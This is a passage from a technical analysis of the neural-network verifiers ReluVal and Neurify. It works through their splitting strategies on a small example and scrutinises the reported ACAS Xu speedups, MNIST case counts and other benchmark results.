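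Both scores also share a limitation that Henriksen points out. They measure only the direct effect of a node on the output, whereas splitting an early node also tightens the relaxations of the neurons after it. On the other hand, a split in a late layer is cheaper, since the bounds of earlier layers can stay as they are. The gradient reflects neither consideration. (In fully connected networks, Henriksen adds, the released program goes through the layers in order instead of ranking all nodes together.)

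As in ReluVal, a poor choice makes the tree larger but never makes a proof invalid.

### The same property in two search trees

The network f = ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y), with x and y in [−1, 1], is small enough for a reader to follow both searches to the end. Its true maximum is 2, so the property f ≤ 2.5 holds, but neither ReluVal nor Neurify can prove it on the first pass.

Neurify starts with the upper function x + 2, which reaches 3 at x = 1. If the solver returns x = 1 and y = 0, the real network gives f = 2, so the counterexample is spurious. Both nodes have the same gradient, so either may go first. Here it is x + y:

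| Region | Upper function for f | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x + 2 | 3 | split x + y |
| x + y ≤ 0 | (x − y)/2 + 1 | 2 | safe |
| x + y ≥ 0 | 3x/2 + y/2 + 1 | 3 | split x − y |
| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≤ 0 | x + y | 2 | safe |
| x + y ≥ 0 and x − y ≥ 0 | 2x | 2 | safe |

In the second row, the first ReLU outputs 0 and only the second needs a relaxation. Its pre-activation x − y still covers [−2, 2] on this half of the square, so its upper line is (x − y)/2 + 1. In the third row, the first ReLU outputs exactly x + y, and adding the same line gives 3x/2 + y/2 + 1. This upper bound reaches 3 at x = y = 1, where the network's output is again 2. After the second split, no ReLU needs a relaxation. The tree has three leaves, and Neurify has examined a total of five regions.

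With its monotonicity shortcut switched off, ReluVal works on the same property using constants and boxes. When x + y and x − y both have an uncertain sign, the gradient interval is [0, 2] for x and [−1, 1] for y. If only one sign is uncertain, the largest absolute slopes are still 2 and 1. The score for x is therefore twice its width, and the score for y is its width. If the scores tie, ReluVal splits y. Swapping y for −y exchanges the two ReLUs, so the two halves behave identically after the split on y, and the table shows only the half with negative y.

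| Range of x | Range of y | Upper function for f | Largest value | Scores of x and y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 and 2 | halve x |
| [−1, 0] | [−1, 1] | 1 + 1 | 2 | – | safe |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | 2 + 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 | halve y |
| [0, 1] | [−1, 0] | 1 + (x − y) | 3 | 2 and 1 | halve x |
| [0, ½] | [−1, 0] | ½ + (x − y) | 2 | – | safe |
| [½, 1] | [−1, 0] | 1 + (x − y) | 3 | 1 and 1 | halve y |
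| [½, 1] | [−1, −½] | ½ + (x − y) | 2.5 | – | safe |
| [½, 1] | [−½, 0] | 2x | 2 | – | safe |

ReluVal examines 13 boxes in total and ends with seven safe ones: three in the half shown, three in its mirror image, and the box with negative x. The samples from the middle of each box never violate the property, since f is at most 2 everywhere. If ReluVal breaks ties in favour of x instead, the search ends with nine safe boxes. Two of the seven boxes have upper bounds exactly equal to the limit of 2.5, so a program that rounds its upper bounds upwards might have to halve them once more.

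With the shortcut on, ReluVal doesn't need to split. The gradient interval for x on the whole square is [0, 2], so f never decreases as x grows, and it is enough to check x = −1 and x = 1. At x = −1, both ReLUs return 0. At x = 1, neither pre-activation is negative, so f = (1 + y) + (1 − y) = 2. ReluVal thus gets the exact range [0, 2].

It would be wrong to conclude from "three against seven" that neurons are better places to split than inputs. Neurify changed the bounds as well as the splits, and here either change is enough on its own:

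| Final regions needed to prove f ≤ 2.5 | Constant bounds | Neurify's lines |
|---|---|---|
| Halving inputs (shortcut off) | 7 | 3 |
| Splitting neurons | 3 | 3 |

With Neurify's lines, halving x gives upper bounds of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right. Halving the right half along y lowers the bound to exactly 2.5 on both parts, which completes the proof with three boxes. Conversely, splitting neurons with ReluVal's constants ends with the same three regions as Neurify. The bounds are 4 on the whole square, 2 where x + y ≤ 0 and 4 where x + y ≥ 0, and they become exact after the second split.

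### The same network with 784 inputs

Splitting neurons is an advantage when the network has many inputs. Suppose the two ReLUs stay the same, but x is now the average of 392 pixels and y the average of 392 others, with every pixel in [−1, 1]. The pair (x, y) can still be any point of the square, so Neurify's tree is the same as before, with three leaves. The linear programs now have 784 variables, but there are still only two neurons to split.

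Input bisection can no longer halve x or y. It can only halve a pixel, and that moves one end of the range of x or y by at most 1/392. Even with Neurify's lines, k such steps lower the upper bound on f by at most 2k/392. The bound has to fall from 3 to 2.5, so every branch of the tree needs at least 98 halvings. This makes at least 2⁹⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10²⁹, for a property that two neuron splits settle. (The monotonicity shortcut would again rescue ReluVal, but only because f happens never to decrease in any of the first 392 pixels.)

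The example is extreme, since real image classifiers have many more than two overestimated nodes. Input splitting can work better when a network has few inputs and many neurons. For example, a network with one input and a hundred overestimated nodes may need only a few cuts along that input, because each cut can settle dozens of neurons at once. Henriksen reports that splitting in small layers worked much better than splitting in large ones in his experiments, so he expects input splitting to do well when the input layer is small.

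### Why the search must end

On the original two-input network, the property f ≤ 2 holds with no margin, and ReluVal never proves it with the shortcut off. Some box always contains the corner x = y = 1. As long as that box has any width, x − y takes both signs in it, so the constant that replaces the second ReLU pushes the upper bound above 2. Neurify proves f ≤ 2 with the same three leaves as before, because the largest value in each is exactly 2.

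In the supplement to the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues state the general result as a lemma. If a network has n overestimated nodes in a region, splitting all of them gives 2ⁿ cases, and the computed output is exact in each case. They derive this from the fact that the bounds are exact for a network without overestimated nodes. Once the search has split every such node, the network is a single linear function on the part of the region covered by each case.

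If the solver finds no violation in an exact case, the property holds there. If it finds one, the counterexample is real, because the relaxed problem matches the real network at that point. The search therefore proves or refutes the property after at most 2ⁿ cases, which makes Neurify complete, apart from rounding errors and time limits.

The full tree has 2ⁿ leaves, about 10³⁰ for n = 100, but this number is a poor guide to how hard a given property is to prove. The example has n = 2 and so four possible cases, yet three leaves were enough to prove f ≤ 2.5 because the bound was already low enough where x + y ≤ 0. Neurify needs no split to prove f ≤ 3.5 for the same network and region.

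Some cases may also be empty because no input produces that combination of signs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron changes sign along a straight line. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces, so at most 56 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations can occur. With hundreds of inputs, ten or even a hundred boundaries can cross so that every combination is possible. Neurify therefore depends on tight bounds and a good order of splitting to close branches early.

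### Splitting a neuron in a deeper layer

In the examples so far, every split neuron was in the first hidden layer, where the pre-activation is an exact linear function of the inputs. The condition "pre-activation at least zero" is then a linear inequality that can be added directly to the linear program. For a deeper neuron, Neurify may have only two linear functions that bound the pre-activation from below and above. Wang and colleagues describe splitting with a single equation, which they say is for simplicity, but this leaves out the difficulty of having two bounds instead of an exact function.

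The second-layer neuron from the earlier example has pre-activation z = ReLU(x) − ¼, for x in [−1, 1]. Its lower function is x/2 − ¼ and its upper function is x/2 + ¼. The true boundary between the two cases is at x = ¼, where neither function crosses zero.

It is tempting to define the positive case by requiring the lower function to be at least zero, and the negative case by requiring the upper function to be at most zero. These conditions give x ≥ ½ and x ≤ −½, and the search would never look at the inputs in between. A proof built on them would be unsound. The valid conditions are weaker. If z ≥ 0, then the upper function must be at least zero, and if z ≤ 0, the lower function must be at most zero:

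| Case | True region | Valid linear condition | Region it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≥ 0 | x ≥ ¼ | x/2 + ¼ ≥ 0 | x ≥ −½ |
| z ≤ 0 | x ≤ ¼ | x/2 − ¼ ≤ 0 | x ≤ ½ |

The two allowed regions overlap between −½ and ½, so the solver searches this half of the range twice. The split still helps, because the neuron's output is exactly 0 in the second case, but the split restricts the inputs much less than it should. Henriksen uses conditions of this kind in his verifier, VeriNet, which builds on Neurify.

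Liu and colleagues avoid the overlap by making three cases instead of two: both functions at least zero, both at most zero, or the lower one negative and the upper one positive. For the neuron above, these are x ≥ ½, x ≤ −½ and the values between. They write that none of the three introduces any over-approximation. This is true of the step itself, because no function changes sign within a case, so none needs a new sloping line. But errors from earlier layers remain. For example, the middle case bounds the neuron's output between 0 and x/2 + ¼. At x = ½ this upper bound is ½, while the true output is ¼.

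The difficulty disappears once the search has split the earlier neurons. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x, so z is exactly x − ¼ and its boundary is correctly at x = ¼. For x ≤ 0, z is −¼, so its ReLU needs no split. The completeness lemma therefore still holds, since its exact cases are those in which no overestimated node remains on the way to the output.

The order of splits still affects the amount of work. If the search splits a deep neuron and then one in an earlier layer, the deep neuron's two bounding functions change, and the program has to rewrite the inequality it has already given to the solver. Henriksen found that adding and removing constraints in his own verifier sometimes took close to 40% of the running time, much more than solving the linear programs. A search that finishes each layer before moving to the next avoids this problem.

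Another remedy is Ehlers's larger linear program, which gives every neuron its own variable, so the condition z ≥ 0 constrains a single variable and is exact at any depth. Later, Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* introduced a more efficient encoding of split constraints.

### Where Neurify still halves the input

Neurify kept input bisection for changes in brightness and contrast, where only one quantity varies however many pixels the image has. For brightness, this quantity is an amount δ added to every pixel, and the property allows any δ between −ε and ε. For contrast, it is a factor that multiplies every pixel.

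Neurify halves the ranges of all the pixels at the same time. The first cut separates the darker images, with each pixel in [x − ε, x], from the brighter ones, with each pixel in [x, x + ε]. These are the diagonal boxes of the convergence formula in the ReluVal paper. If the pixels vary independently, the boxes miss most of the region, including images in which one pixel gets darker and another brighter. A uniform change in brightness can't produce any of the missing images, so the boxes are enough to verify that case.

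Dividing the brightness range into N pieces therefore takes only N boxes, whatever the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues applied this to a self-driving car network with 30,000 inputs. Henriksen thinks it is reasonable to assume that, for such properties, halving everything at once has a huge advantage over splitting one neuron at a time, but he found no experiment comparing the two.

Henriksen also reports that the implementation the Columbia group used for its ACAS Xu experiments still split the input ranges and closely resembled ReluVal's algorithm. The Neurify paper doesn't mention this. Input bisection suits these networks, which have only five inputs but layers of 50 ReLUs. If Henriksen is right, though, a faster time on ACAS Xu isn't necessarily evidence for splitting neurons.

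## Timing comparison on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues at Columbia compared Neurify with ReluVal and Reluplex on 15 properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Ten of the properties, φ1 to φ10, come from the *Reluplex* paper (2017), and the group had added the other five for its ReluVal paper.

Property φ1 concerns an intruder that is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the aircraft using the system. The score for "clear of conflict", the advisory that no turn is needed, must then be at most 1,500. Low scores are better, so this limits how badly the network can rate this advisory. Property φ2 covers the same inputs and requires only that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, and therefore worst, score of the five advisories.

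In property φ11, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, and "strong right" must always score better than "clear of conflict". Property φ5 uses the same network and inputs but requires "strong right" to score better than all four other advisories. It is harder to prove, and all three verifiers took longer on it.

The table gives the times in seconds for eight of the properties. Where a property applies to several networks, the time is the total for all of them.

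| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify | ReluVal ÷ Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 45 | over 443,561 | 14,603 | 459 | 31.8 |
| φ2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 | 7.1 |
| φ3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 | 31.7 |
| φ5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21.4 | 10.1 |
| φ6 | 1 | 220,331 | 46.6 | 1.48 | 31.5 |
| φ8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40.4 | 33.2 | 1.2 |
| φ11 | 1 | 4,395 | 27.9 | 0.62 | 45.0 |
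| φ12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.104 | 0.13 | 0.8 |
| All 15 properties | 176 | over 1,513,100 | 177,844 | 19,301 | 9.2 |

Neurify was faster than ReluVal on 14 of the 15 properties and 0.026 seconds slower on the other, φ12. It took less than eight minutes instead of four hours on φ1, and four and a half hours instead of almost 33 on φ2. The group wrote five of the properties itself, but these did not favor Neurify, whose average speedup was 14.4 times on them and 16.4 times on the ten older ones.

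### Testing the "20×"

Wang and colleagues write that Neurify is on average 20 times faster than ReluVal. Only four of the 15 properties reach that ratio, and the usual averages are all lower:

| Way of averaging | ReluVal ÷ Neurify | Reluplex ÷ Neurify |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the 15 ratios | 15.7 | 14,160 |
| Median | 10.1 | 1,086 |
| Geometric mean | 10.0 | about 1,200 |
| Ratio of total times | 9.2 | 78 |
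| Arithmetic mean, each property counted once per network | 20.0 | about 1,570 |

The arithmetic mean is the highest of the first four because a few large ratios pull it up. The ratios add up to 236, and the four properties with ratios above 30 account for 140 of that. A slowdown can't offset them, because a ratio has no upper limit but can't fall below zero.

This makes the arithmetic mean depend on which program's time is on top of the fraction. Suppose program A is ten times faster than program B on one problem and ten times slower on another. The average of the ratios 10 and 0.1 is 5.05, so A appears about five times faster. Dividing the other way gives the same two ratios, so B also appears about five times faster.

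The ACAS Xu times have the same problem. On average, Neurify took 21% of ReluVal's time per property, a speedup of 4.7 rather than 15.7. More than a third of that 21% comes from φ12, which both programs settled in about a tenth of a second.

The geometric mean, the fifteenth root of the product of the 15 ratios, is 10.0 in one direction and 1/10.0 in the other. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on summarizing benchmark results, recommends the geometric mean for this kind of data and warns that the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions.

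Hoefler (2017) objects in slides on benchmarking that the geometric mean has no clear interpretation, since it doesn't measure how long the whole workload took. In his example, a compiler is 20% faster on three programs and 20% slower on a fourth. It looks 10% faster on average, but the fourth program runs so much longer that the compiler is 10% slower overall. His rule is to use arithmetic means only for costs, such as running times.

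By that rule the figure to quote is the ratio of total times, 9.2. It too is an average of the 15 ratios, but each property counts in proportion to the time Neurify spent on it. Property φ2 takes up 85% of Neurify's total, and its ratio is only 7.1. The other 14 properties together have a ratio of 21.6, so the result is

0.854 × 7.1 + 0.146 × 21.6 ≈ 9.2.

The ratio of totals therefore depends mostly on φ2, and leaving it out would more than double the ratio. The geometric mean would only change from 10.0 to 10.2. The two measures agree on the full set partly by luck, but "about ten times faster" is a fair summary of the table. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues also put the improvement over earlier work at about one order of magnitude.

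The arithmetic mean of the ratios does come to 20.0 if each property counts once for every network it is checked on. The first four properties then supply 163 of the 176 entries, and φ1 and φ3, both with ratios near 32, make up almost half of the total. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated their figure. The same method gives 216 for ReluVal's speedup over Reluplex, which the ReluVal paper puts at 200, so the group may have computed both figures this way.

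It would still be an arithmetic mean of ratios. It also counts each of the 45 networks in φ1 as 31.8 times faster, although the published times are totals and the individual speedups could vary widely.

### The "5,000×" over Reluplex

The second headline figure is less consistent. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that Neurify is 5,000 times faster than Reluplex "on average", but in the section on ACAS Xu they write "up to 5,000×".

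The 5,000 figure can't be the maximum, because five properties have higher ratios. On φ6, Neurify took 1.48 seconds and Reluplex took more than 61 hours, a ratio of 148,872. The figure also doesn't match any of the averages in the table above, which range from 78 to 14,160.

The averages are this far apart because the ratios themselves range from 7.5 to nearly 150,000. φ6 alone supplies 70% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean, and without it the mean falls from 14,160 to about 4,540. The ratio of totals is much smaller because Neurify spent most of its time on φ2, where its advantage over Reluplex was smallest. (The paper prints this advantage as "> 8×", but the times it lists give 7.5.)

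All these averages are lower bounds, since Reluplex reached its time limit on φ1, φ7, φ13 and φ14. The limits varied between properties, so each ratio depends partly on the limit chosen. With a limit of 24 hours instead of 48 on φ13, the reported ratio would have been half as large.

A fifth timeout may have gone unmarked. The Columbia group's time for Reluplex on φ8 is 43,200.01 seconds, almost exactly 12 hours. *Reluplex* reports a counterexample for this property after 40,102 seconds. On the six properties that Reluplex proved in full in the original experiments, the Columbia group's times are 12% to 24% longer than the original times. With a similar slowdown on φ8, Reluplex would have needed at least 44,700 seconds, so a 12-hour limit would have stopped it before it found the counterexample.

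### Reused times and different conditions

All the ReluVal and Reluplex times in the Neurify paper match those in the ReluVal paper, most of them to a hundredth of a second. Repeated runs would not agree so closely, so the group almost certainly copied the earlier results and made new runs only for Neurify.

It isn't clear that the reused ReluVal results were obtained under the same conditions as Neurify's. Neurify ran on a server with 8 processor cores. For ReluVal, Wang and colleagues mention an 8-core machine in the abstract but a 16-core server in their setup. Both programs run in parallel, so if ReluVal had 16 cores, the table understates Neurify's improvement, possibly by a factor of almost two.

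The comparison with Reluplex is probably biased the other way. Wang and colleagues describe solvers of its kind as hard to parallelize. If Reluplex used a single core, the hardware could account for up to a factor of eight in every ratio. That would make little difference on φ6 but could explain the entire advantage on φ2.

The φ2 times may not cover the same networks. The property applies to 36 networks, but in the ReluVal paper the group left out two because Reluplex had reported violations there that were only rounding errors. The Neurify paper includes a note about the rounding errors but not about leaving out networks, and its summary lists 178 ACAS Xu cases, two more than the 176 in the ReluVal comparison. Neurify's 16,492 seconds may therefore cover all 36 networks and ReluVal's 117,243 seconds only 34. In that case, too, the improvement would be larger than the table suggests.

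### Proofs and counterexamples in the same total

The times also cover both proofs and searches for counterexamples, and a search can stop at the first real violation. Most of the 15 totals don't separate the two. This matters most for φ2, which is false for nearly all the networks it is checked on.

*Reluplex* lists counterexamples to φ2 for 35 of the 36 networks. It attributes them to the networks' strong tendency to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away, which was later judged acceptable. Without the two false alarms, 33 networks violate the property and three satisfy it. Neurify never reached its limit of one hour per case on ACAS Xu, so the three proofs took at most 10,800 of the 16,492 seconds, and at least 5,692 seconds must have gone into finding violations.

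How long Neurify takes to find a violation on ACAS Xu depends partly on luck because, according to *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), it tests random points in the input region. In the paper's tests on φ1 to φ4 for all 45 networks, Neurify proved 133 cases in 1,438 seconds, about 11 seconds each, and found 39 violations in 4,167 seconds, about 107 seconds each.

The ratio of total times is thus a weak measure of how much better Neurify is at proving properties, because it depends heavily on searches for counterexamples to φ2. Property φ1 is better evidence. *Reluplex* proved it for 41 networks and reached its time limit on the other four, so almost all the work on φ1 consists of proofs. Neurify was 32 times faster than ReluVal on this property.

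### Which change made Neurify faster

To measure the effects of the new bounds and the new splits separately, the group would have needed at least one more version of the program:

| | Splitting inputs | Splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds | ReluVal | no times for ACAS Xu |
| Sloping lines | no times for ACAS Xu | Neurify, as published |

Wang and colleagues built the version in the lower left corner, which combines ReluVal's bisection with the new bounds, but they report results for it only on MNIST. The ACAS Xu times therefore can't show how much of the tenfold gain came from the new bounds and how much from splitting ReLUs.

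The programs also differ in ways unrelated to either idea. ReluVal has around 3,000 lines of C code and Neurify about 26,000. Both use the same library for matrix multiplication and round their bounds outwards, but a rewrite on this scale can change running times by itself. The ratio also includes any such effect, which can't be separated out without a version that changes only one thing.

There are good reasons to credit the bounds with the speedup. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on ACAS Xu to the new relaxation and describe ReluVal's constants as the weakness it removed. Better bounds could plausibly produce a tenfold speedup even with input bisection, since a tree three or four levels shallower could be enough if the time per box stayed the same.

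*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* describes Neurify in a way that also agrees with Henriksen's account that the program still splits inputs on ACAS Xu. If the group used that version for its published times, those times belong in the lower left corner, and the tenfold gain is evidence that the sloping lines help.

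## Case counts and ablations on MNIST and larger inputs

For MNIST, Wang and colleagues reported how many cases each verifier decided rather than running times. A case is one image at one radius ε, and a verifier decides it by proving the image robust or finding a counterexample within a time limit. The paper gives no speedup factor for these networks, and the "20×" figure applies only to ACAS Xu. A speedup can't be calculated from the counts, because if a run stops undecided after ten minutes, the time it would still have needed is unknown.

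The case counts are still the better test of the switch from bisecting inputs to splitting ReLUs, because MNIST images have too many inputs for bisection to work well.

### Where ReluVal stopped

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on 1,000 random MNIST images, using the network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLUs. It proved 956 images robust at ε = 1 and 721 at ε = 2, and the share proved dropped quickly towards zero at larger ε. Pixel values evidently run from 0 to 255, so even ε = 2 allows a change of less than 1% of the brightness scale.

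The introduction to the ReluVal paper gives another figure, 39.4% of 5,000 images at radii up to 5, which appears to pool the same 1,000 images over five radii. If so, ReluVal completed about 1,970 proofs, only about 290 of them at radii 3, 4 and 5 combined. The share proved falls as the radius grows, so ReluVal would have proved at most about 100 of the 1,000 images at ε = 5.

One of the networks in the Neurify paper has the same layout and almost the same accuracy (98.27% compared with 98.28%). With an hour per case, Neurify proved 96 of 100 images robust at ε = 1, 87 at ε = 2 and 79 at ε = 5. There was almost no room for improvement at ε = 1, but at ε = 5 the share of proved images rose from at most 10% to 79%.

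This comparison is rough, because the images differ and the ReluVal paper doesn't state a time limit for MNIST. But Wang and colleagues also ran both programs side by side on 50 images per property, with a 20-minute limit, and ReluVal always timed out at radii of 5 and above. Today's annual competition avoids differences in images and time limits. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe eight teams running their verifiers on shared benchmarks and hardware of equal cost.

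GPUs wouldn't have reduced ReluVal's timeouts much, though Wang and colleagues suggested in the ReluVal paper that they could. A machine 1,000 times faster can search about ten more levels of the tree, enough to halve the ranges of ten more of the 784 pixels on each branch.

### Separating the bounds from the splits

On MNIST, Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal, Neurify, and ReluVal with Neurify's sloping lines, an intermediate version that is missing from the ACAS Xu results. They ran each program on 100 random images and three fully connected networks, at radii from 1 to 10, with a limit of ten minutes per case.

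| Program | Bounds | Splits | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | constants | inputs | baseline |
| ReluVal with new bounds | sloping lines | inputs | about 15% more than ReluVal |
| Neurify | sloping lines | neurons | up to 65% more than ReluVal |

The top two rows differ only in their bounds, so the modest 15% gain comes from adding the sloping lines to a program that still halves inputs. Wang and colleagues report that this intermediate version usually still timed out at large radii. This is expected because halving a single pixel's range barely tightens the bounds.

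The bottom two rows show the effect of splitting neurons instead of inputs, but the paper gives no separate figure for it. Subtracting 15 from 65 doesn't work, since the 15% is an average and the 65% is a maximum. (The paper's wording is "up to 65% more cases on average", which could also mean the highest of several averages.)

The percentages are also ambiguous. With 100 images, "15% more" could mean 15 more images or 15% more than ReluVal's count. If ReluVal decided 20 images, the new count would be 35 on the first reading and 23 on the second. The first reading is more likely, because "18.88% more cases" elsewhere in the paper demonstrably means percentage points.

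Neurify also differs from the intermediate version in more than how it splits. It calls a linear solver, tests different points for violations and is a much larger program. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version that splits neurons but keeps ReluVal's constants, so the experiment can't show whether neuron splitting would have worked on MNIST without the sloping lines. It worked without them in the small two-ReLU network, but MNIST networks can have hundreds of uncertain ReLUs.

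### How much narrower the output ranges are

A separate test measured the bounds without any search. Wang and colleagues computed output ranges for 100 images at five radii from 1 to 25 and averaged their widths:

| Hidden layers | Naive interval arithmetic | Neurify's bounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 24 ReLUs | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 50 and 50 ReLUs | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 512 and 512 ReLUs | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

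The ranges become roughly half as wide. The paper describes this as tightening them "by at least 100%" because it divides the difference in width by the smaller width instead of the larger one.

On these networks, Neurify halves the output width in a single pass. If all pixels contributed equally, input bisection would have to halve every pixel's interval to narrow the output as much.

The table lists naive interval arithmetic as its baseline, which is looser than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. If that label is right, the table measures the combined benefit of symbolic formulas and sloping lines, so it overstates Neurify's advantage over ReluVal. But the accompanying text cites the ReluVal paper for the baseline, so the comparison may actually be with ReluVal's own bounds. The figure of 59.64% less overestimation than symbolic intervals does compare the two systems, but the Neurify paper doesn't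 break it down by network or radius.

The averages also give the most weight to large radii, where the ranges are widest and proofs are rare anyway.

### The convolutional network with and without refinement

The clearest evidence for splitting neurons comes from a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 random images at each of eight radii, first with Neurify's linear bounds alone and then with the full search. Their supplement breaks down the full search's results into proofs and violations, and the totals match at every radius.

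| ε | Undecided, bounds alone | Undecided, full search | Proved robust, full search | Violated, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

The bounds alone settled 416 of the 800 cases, and the full search decided 151 more, an average of 18.88 per radius. The paper reports this average as "18.88% more". Relative to the 416 cases, the increase is 36%.

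At small radii, splitting neurons helps mostly by completing more proofs. At ε = 5, it reduces the number of undecided cases from 58 to 12. The full search found only two violations at this radius, so at least 44 of the 46 newly decided cases are proofs. Splitting can therefore complete proofs that the linear bounds alone can't, on a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of ReLUs.

At ε = 25, undecided cases fall from 100 to 45, but all 55 decided cases are violations. Over the three largest radii, Neurify decided 85 cases, 84 as violations and one as a proof. The number of proofs falls from 86 at ε = 5 to 1 at ε = 10. The 90 undecided images at ε = 10 may or may not be robust.

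It is doubtful that splitting accounts for the violations found. A conference reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues asked how the version without refinement handles false positives. If it never tests the point that the linear solver returns, it can't report any violations, and every violation then counts as a gain from refinement, even one that the full program finds before its first split. The reviewer also asked why that version has timeouts, since a single pass has nothing to repeat. "Timeout" in its column presumably means "undecided".

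The counts are consistent with this, because the number of cases the bounds alone leave undecided is never smaller than the number of violations the full search finds. If this is right, the 151 extra cases are 91 violations and 60 proofs. If the bounds-only version did find some of the seven violations at small radii, there are slightly more extra proofs, at most 67.

The paper's main summary table lists 91 safe cases and 476 violated ones for this network, but the counts in the supplement add up to 476 safe and 91 violated. The supplement has to be right, because its proofs become rarer and its violations more common as the radius grows. The summary table has evidently swapped the two numbers.

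### Proofs and violations on the fully connected networks

Results on the fully connected networks are more varied. The table shows how many proofs and violations Neurify found across 100 images, with a limit of one hour per case. Any remaining cases timed out.

| ReLUs | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 85 and 15 | 73 and 27 | 71 and 29 | 34 and 66 | 4 and 96 |
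| 100 | 100 and 0 | 89 and 11 | 68 and 26 | 9 and 74 | 5 and 83 |
| 1,024 | 96 and 0 | 87 and 4 | 79 and 8 | 33 and 6 | 27 and 23 |

On the largest of these networks, 33 of the 39 cases Neurify decided at ε = 10 are proofs, so its results at larger radii are not all counterexamples. ReluVal always timed out at this radius.

All three networks have 784 inputs, but Neurify decided every case on the smallest and only 39 cases at ε = 10 on the largest. The limit now depends on how many ReLUs the search may have to split and how loose their bounds are, not on the number of inputs.

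The same reviewer noticed that the number of decided cases sometimes rises with the radius, although the problem should get harder. On the network with 100 ReLUs, the count rises from 83 at ε = 10 to 88 at ε = 15 because violations increase from 74 to 83, while proofs fall from 9 to 5. In the final paper, Wang and colleagues explain that violations are easy to find at large radii because they are so frequent.

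Neurify's choice of test points also helps it find violations. Its first test point generally changes all 784 pixels, each in the direction that the bounds suggest is most likely to cause a misclassification. ReluVal starts from the original image, in the middle of the box, and each halving of the box changes only one pixel of its test point. Some of Neurify's advantage at large radii must come from this difference, which has little to do with how it splits.

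Neurify's search still misses violations. On the largest fully connected network, the number it finds drops from 8 at ε = 5 to 6 at ε = 10, although any violation within the smaller radius also lies within the larger one. Unless the group drew new images for each radius, Neurify missed at least two violations at ε = 10 that it had found in the easier search at ε = 5.

Wang and colleagues present the violations as a strength of the method. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which follows gradients from a starting image towards a wrong label, on 60 cases that Neurify had shown to be violated. The attack found violations in 43% of the cases from five random starting points and in 47% from twenty.

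The selection favors Neurify, which scores 60 out of 60 by design. It excludes cases in which Neurify timed out but the attack would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues had used the same design to test ReluVal on ACAS Xu, where the attack found 6 of 40 known violations from ten starting points and 24 from fifty. Both tests show that the attack misses real violations, but neither shows which method finds more.

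Later work doesn't settle that question either. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a gradient attack was the fastest way to find counterexamples, but the paper draws no general conclusion about whether attacks or verifiers, Neurify among them, are more effective. According to *SoundnessBench* (2024), many verifiers now run an attack first and start the computationally heavy proof search only if it fails. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, look for ways to use such attacks more broadly. A verifier that starts with an attack could probably find many of the 84 large-radius violations on the convolutional network without splitting a neuron, but the 60 or so extra proofs would be harder to get this way.

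### Malware and driving networks

The largest input spaces in the Neurify paper belong to three networks trained on Drebin, a collection of Android apps. Each network has 545,334 inputs, but they have only 100, 210 and 400 ReLUs. The property to verify is that adding permissions to a malicious app never makes the network classify it as benign. Wang and colleagues tested 100 malicious apps at five settings from 10 to 200, presumably the number of permissions an attacker may add. With an hour per case, Neurify decided 479, 459 and 324 of the 500 cases on the three networks, so again more ReLUs made the problem harder. The paper's summary table lists 1,192 safe cases and 70 violated ones in total, but its detailed table has these the other way round. The summary is probably correct, because in the detailed table the number of "safe" apps rises with the setting, and more freedom for the attacker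 can't make an app safer. These results are only indirect evidence for neuron splitting, since the group reports no ReluVal runs on these networks.

DAVE, a convolutional network that steers a car, has 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues call Neurify the first system to scale to a network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. The property requires the steering angle to stay within 30 degrees of its original value. When every pixel could change independently, Neurify proved five of ten images safe at ε = 1, one at ε = 2 and none at ε = 5, where it found seven violations. It proved all ten safe when the whole image became brighter or darker by up to 10, and all ten when the contrast changed by 1%. Neurify handles brightness and contrast by halving the input range, so half of the DAVE cases provide no evidence for splitting neurons. The summary table lists 220 cases, but ten images at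 five settings for each of four kinds of change make 200. *DNNV* (2021), which describes a tool that translates problems between verifiers, also gives 200. In its list of benchmarks, the Neurify paper is the only user of the Drebin and DAVE sets.

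## The released code and tests by other researchers

The programs that other researchers have tested differ from the ones described in the 2018 papers. In 2019 Henriksen modified Neurify's source code to compare it with VeriNet, his own verifier. He reports that the code has a newer way of computing bounds, a simpler order of splits than the published one, and a mistake that can invalidate proofs on convolutional networks.

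### One function and separate error terms

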